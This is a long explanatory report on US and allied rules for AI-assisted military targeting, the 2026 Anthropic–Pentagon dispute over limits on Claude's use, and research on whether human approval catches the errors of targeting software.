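The United States has also been removing civilian protections while expanding its use of AI. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. If civilian deaths rise, the totals alone will not show whether the software or the cuts are to blame, as in Somalia.

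### Why the missing records matter

To compare strikes with and without AI, researchers would need a record of whether officers used AI in each strike and what it did. The software might find the target in a drone video in one strike and only suggest which aircraft to send in another. Researchers would also need to know how the software labelled the target, whether anyone corrected the label, and who was harmed.

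US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, easily enough to detect even a modest effect of AI on civilian harm if the military had recorded which strikes involved AI and which harmed civilians. If 20% of strikes without AI harmed civilians and AI halved that share, a study of about 200 strikes with AI and 200 without would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI cut the share only to 15%, the study would need about 900 of each. The 217 strikes in Airwars' data are too few to detect a modest effect in either direction.

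Without such records, researchers have to treat every strike after Maven's arrival as an AI strike. If only half of the later strikes in Somalia used the software, any effect on deaths per strike, good or bad, would look half as large as it really was. Researchers would also have to compare similar strikes, because officers may use Maven mostly for targets that appear briefly in towns, where the danger to civilians is high anyway. A raw comparison would then make the software look worse than it is.

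Keeping these records seems feasible. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. Officers could copy that label into the file for each strike, where investigators of civilian deaths could check it. The records would have shown whether Maven helped choose the car that al-Rawi was standing beside. They would be less useful in Somalia today, where Africa Command no longer publishes whether its strikes harmed civilians.

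## Who must approve an attack, and whether approval works as a check

American and Ukrainian officials say a person always makes the final decision to attack. But the published American rules do not require a person to approve each target, and no treaty expressly requires it. Human approval may also fail as a check, because experiments suggest that people often accept a machine's advice when it is wrong.

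### What the US directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon. That judgment covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A commander who sends a drone to search a road for an hour could therefore meet the standard without seeing the truck it hits. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the phrase "human in the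 loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 revision did not add it.

The directive is more exact about who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular flotilla but not a model of tank. An anti-ship missile sent against one flotilla is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same missile sent to attack any destroyer of a given class is autonomous.

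Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, they check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target. In the second, they look for trained operators, clear procedures for switching functions off, and realistic tests against an enemy that adapts. Lawyers also review the weapon at both stages. If the weapon can't stay within its limits of time and place, it must stop the attack or get more input from an operator.

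Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though they still need testing and a legal review. Semi-autonomous weapons are the largest group. Supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles are also exempt when they shoot at objects such as incoming missiles rather than at people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need", and the Pentagon must now notify Congress of each waiver.

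It is hard to say how strict the senior review is in practice. In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon introduced it, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through it. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous enough to need review, or such weapons had received waivers. The Pentagon has said little since about how it applies the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A law now requires an annual report to Congress on approved and deployed autonomous weapons, so lawmakers, at least, should be able to find out how strict the review is.

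Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving "appropriate levels" of human judgment undefined in both the 2012 and 2023 versions of its directive on autonomous weapons. Without a minimum for the time or information a person needs, it is difficult to show that an officer who approved a strike in ten seconds broke the rule. A single minimum would not suit both a missile defence crew, who may have seconds to decide, and the planners of an air campaign, who have days, but the Pentagon could set different minimums for different cases.

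The directive also probably doesn't cover Maven, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. Officers who use Maven still have to obey the law of war, but the software that ranks their targets would not need the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from detection to strike, as a weapon system. That would bring targeting software under the rules, but it would be hard to administer because Central Command keeps adding data sources to Maven, and any of them could change which targets it recommends.

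### How the American rules changed in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. On 5 June President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was due within 90 days, by 3 September, with a review every year after that. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest available.

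Trump's memorandum gives conflicting signs of what the new version might contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. It does not specify how much human judgment an attack needs.

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent a rushed update from shortening testing or limiting operators' judgment. DefenseScoop quotes one of his arguments, that an ally might close its bases or airspace to US forces if an American weapon killed civilians in its territory. An enemy could therefore try to cause such an accident by fooling a poorly tested weapon.

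The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more detailed rules in June. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central file of failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

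Those records would give investigators of civilian deaths much of the information they now lack. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it assigned much of the checking to the Pentagon's test office, whose budget the administration wanted to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass Congress.

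The Pentagon is reorganising to field these weapons faster. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and a memo of 30 November set a target of October 2027 for its first operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists deadlines concerning careers, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, but none concerning rules for approving attacks.

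### Britain, NATO and Ukraine

Other governments and alliances describe the human role in different words. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, collects several of the standards in the table. The Ukrainian entry comes from the defence ministry's public statements.

| Who set the standard | What it asks of people | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Pentagon directive |
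| Britain | "Appropriate human oversight" | Defence ministry policy, JSP 936 |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility | Alliance principles |
| 42 states at the UN | "Meaningful human control" | Joint statement from September 2025 |
| Ukraine | A human decides on each strike | Official statements |

The British policy, JSP 936, dates from November 2024. Its term "oversight" could describe a person who watches a weapon and can stop it, so the word alone does not guarantee that somebody approves each attack. In a related document, Britain goes further and promises "meaningful human control", but adds that this comes through "context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but the qualification leaves Britain close to the American position.

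Ukraine's stated position is the strictest in the table, but its practice varies. The Azov corps requires an operator's approval for its Hornets. However, Mykhailo Fedorov described tests in occupied Crimea of drones that select targets. Those tests are hard to reconcile with the official position unless a person still approved each strike.

According to unconfirmed reports, Ukrainian leaders announced in April 2026 that drones able to choose their own targets were almost ready. Fedorov's narrower claim about testing is better documented. Jamming gives Ukraine an obvious military reason to loosen its rule.

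### What the law of war requires

The law of war gives attackers three main duties, which a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions sets out in detail. Britain and Ukraine have joined that treaty. The United States has not, but accepts that the basic duties bind it.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Under the treaty, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

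Suppose software recognises a fuel tanker with a score of 95%. The score can't show whether an attack would satisfy the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution, because they depend on facts that don't change how the tanker looks. Distinction depends on whether the tanker supplies an army or a petrol station. If it supplies an army, proportionality depends on what is nearby, and the answer changes if the driver parks beside a clinic. Precaution may then require the attackers to wait until the tanker has moved away, or to call off the strike if a bus stops next to it.

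None of the three duties expressly requires a human to approve each attack. They apply to the people who plan and decide on attacks, at whatever stage they do so. A commander might still meet these duties when sending an autonomous weapon into open sea that contains only warships. Sending the same weapon to a road that civilians use would be much harder to defend.

The law requires attackers to take only feasible precautions, which is a problem when a drone finishes an attack after losing its link, because the crew can no longer call it off. A lawyer could still ask whether the crew could have used a weapon that stayed under control, such as a drone on a fibre-optic cable. The decision to use a weapon that nobody can recall may therefore matter more legally than anything that happens in its last ten seconds.

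### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and in a formal group of experts since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that want a preemptive ban. The United States opposes a ban, arguing that automated targeting can hit military objects more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

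Much of the disagreement is about the difference between "control" and "judgment". Supporters of meaningful human control want people to keep control of the weapon's effects, for example by limiting where it operates and being able to stop it. The American standard of judgment can be met by a sound decision to use the weapon. The two standards could lead to opposite conclusions about the drone sent to search a road, even if everybody agreed on the facts.

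The experts met again in Geneva in March 2026, when there was still no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The group's mandate ran until a review conference in November, but no treaty on these weapons was in force when the year's meetings ended. Any text that governments agree on will bind them only after they ratify it. A declaration on responsible military AI that the United States launched in 2023 has 58 supporters, but it is only a political promise.

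### Anthropic's attempt to set limits

Suppliers can also try to restrict what a military does with their software. Anthropic, whose model Claude handled language tasks in Maven, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The company had relaxed its other terms for national security work.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the Pentagon rejected its limits on 27 February. The war with Iran began on 28 February, while Claude was still in use. Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March, and on 6 March the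 Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because the technology isn't ready. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for defence, but said "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". A company that knows how its model fails can reasonably warn about uses it considers unsafe, though it also has a commercial interest in avoiding blame for an accident.

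The government argues that commanders should decide how the military uses AI because they answer to elected leaders and the law, while a company's executives do not. If a supplier could forbid a lawful use, or change its model during a war, troops might lose a system they depended on. Trump's June memorandum therefore tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially alter such a system without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that many people see the policy as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

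This argument is a stronger reason to find another supplier than to call Anthropic a security risk. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought a model without those terms. Designating the company a risk also affects contractors that use Claude in their military work, which puts much more pressure on a company to give in.

Courts have disagreed over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's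 ability to influence its models was part of that risk. The two cases involve different laws, so the California ruling did not cancel the designation upheld in Washington.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, though that is a small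 sample. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

Anthropic's limits would not have affected any known strike. Officers ordered the attacks they planned with Maven, and the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's refusal to accept the limits as a clear sign that it is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. The refusal alone doesn't prove that, because Directive 3000.09 still applied. But the Pentagon can rewrite that directive without the outside consent it would have needed to change a contract with Anthropic.

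### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive at the Pentagon, studied this bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer and could change it after receiving advice that supposedly came from a person or an AI system.

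In one study, people with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an operator's judgment worse. However, the participants were members of the public, and their answers put no lives at risk.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested a decision more like a strike. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second.

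People in these tasks had little to go on except memory and the robot, which probably made them rely on the robot more. Professionals with better information make the same kind of mistake, though experience helps. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, these rates fell to about 20% and 46%.

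General training in AI may not be enough to stop people from accepting its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a model, which they were free to ignore. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73%, against 85% for the doctors who received correct advice.

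The most relevant evidence from 2026 comes from the war with Iran, where Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because nobody measured how often they accepted a wrong recommendation, but it concerns the people who approve strikes, whereas the experiments tested civilians.

A reviewer can also reject good advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person was the better judge and to hurt when the AI was.

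A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a person classifies vehicles as military or civilian and, working alone, is right 70% of the time. With the software, the person accepts its answer in two-thirds of the cases where they disagree. Assume also that the person's mistakes are independent of the software's.

| Who decides | Correct if the software is right 95% of the time | Correct if the software guesses at random |
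|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% | 70% |
| Software alone | 95% | 50% |
| Person who gives way in two-thirds of disagreements | 87% | 57% |

A reviewer who cannot tell when the software is likely to be wrong does better with good software than a person working alone, but worse than the software itself. If the software is bad, the reviewer would do better to ignore it. Human approval therefore does not automatically add safety, but it helps if the reviewer can tell when the software is likely to be wrong.

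### What approval needs

To catch the software's errors, a reviewer usually needs information that the software didn't have. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong because of old database entries. If reviewers see only the same entries, they will approve all 50 however long they look. If they also check recent images that reveal half of the errors, 25 wrong targets remain.

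Approval works as a check only if the person approving an attack has enough information to recognize a wrong target, and the time and authority to stop the attack.

| What the reviewer needs | What can go wrong without it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A Hornet operator may have about 16 seconds before the drone reaches the vehicle | Record how long each review takes |
| Independent information | The reviewer confirms an error in the database | Compare what the reviewer and the software each used |
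| Training on the software's actual errors | The reviewer trusts a confident label in conditions where the software often fails | Test reviewers on known mistakes |
| Authority to refuse | An officer approves a doubtful target to keep up with the commander's pace | See what happens to officers who reject targets |
| A record | Investigators cannot establish what the software proposed or why a person agreed | Audit a sample of files |

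The share of proposed targets that reviewers reject is, by itself, a poor measure of whether approval works as a check. A 1% rejection rate could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers are not checking its proposals properly. A military could find out which by planting false targets among the proposals in an exercise, much as a navy lays dummy mines to test a search. If the false targets were 100 schools and clinics and reviewers approved 60 of them, they would have caught only 40% of those errors.

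Responsibility should also depend on the conditions under which an officer approves an attack. An officer who has ten seconds and one line of text can do little more than accept the proposal, yet may take the blame if it is wrong. The commander who set that pace had more control over the outcome. Investigators who looked only at who approved the attack would miss the commander's decision, which made a proper review impossible.

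### Human error and the cost of delay

People also make terrible mistakes without bad advice from AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. More trust in the computer might have saved the passengers. In August 2021 American drone operators watched a car in Kabul on live video for hours but still mistook ordinary behaviour for preparation for an attack. The resulting strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

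Machines have made comparable errors with a person nominally in charge. In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British jet as an incoming missile. Its crew, who had very little time to question the classification, fired and killed both airmen. These cases give reason to doubt that adding a human makes an attack safe, though they don't show whether people or software make fewer mistakes overall.

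Waiting for approval can also cause deaths. In 30 seconds, a jet-powered Shahed flies another 4 or 5 km towards a city, and a missile leaves even less time. This is a strong argument for letting defences fire automatically at incoming weapons, especially because most of them have no one aboard.

The argument is weaker for a truck on a shared road. Letting the truck go may allow ammunition to reach the front, where it could kill soldiers, but attacking too quickly may kill a civilian driver. The argument is weaker still for a fixed building on a list that planners prepared before a war. The school at Minab could not move, and checking a recent image would have taken very little time.
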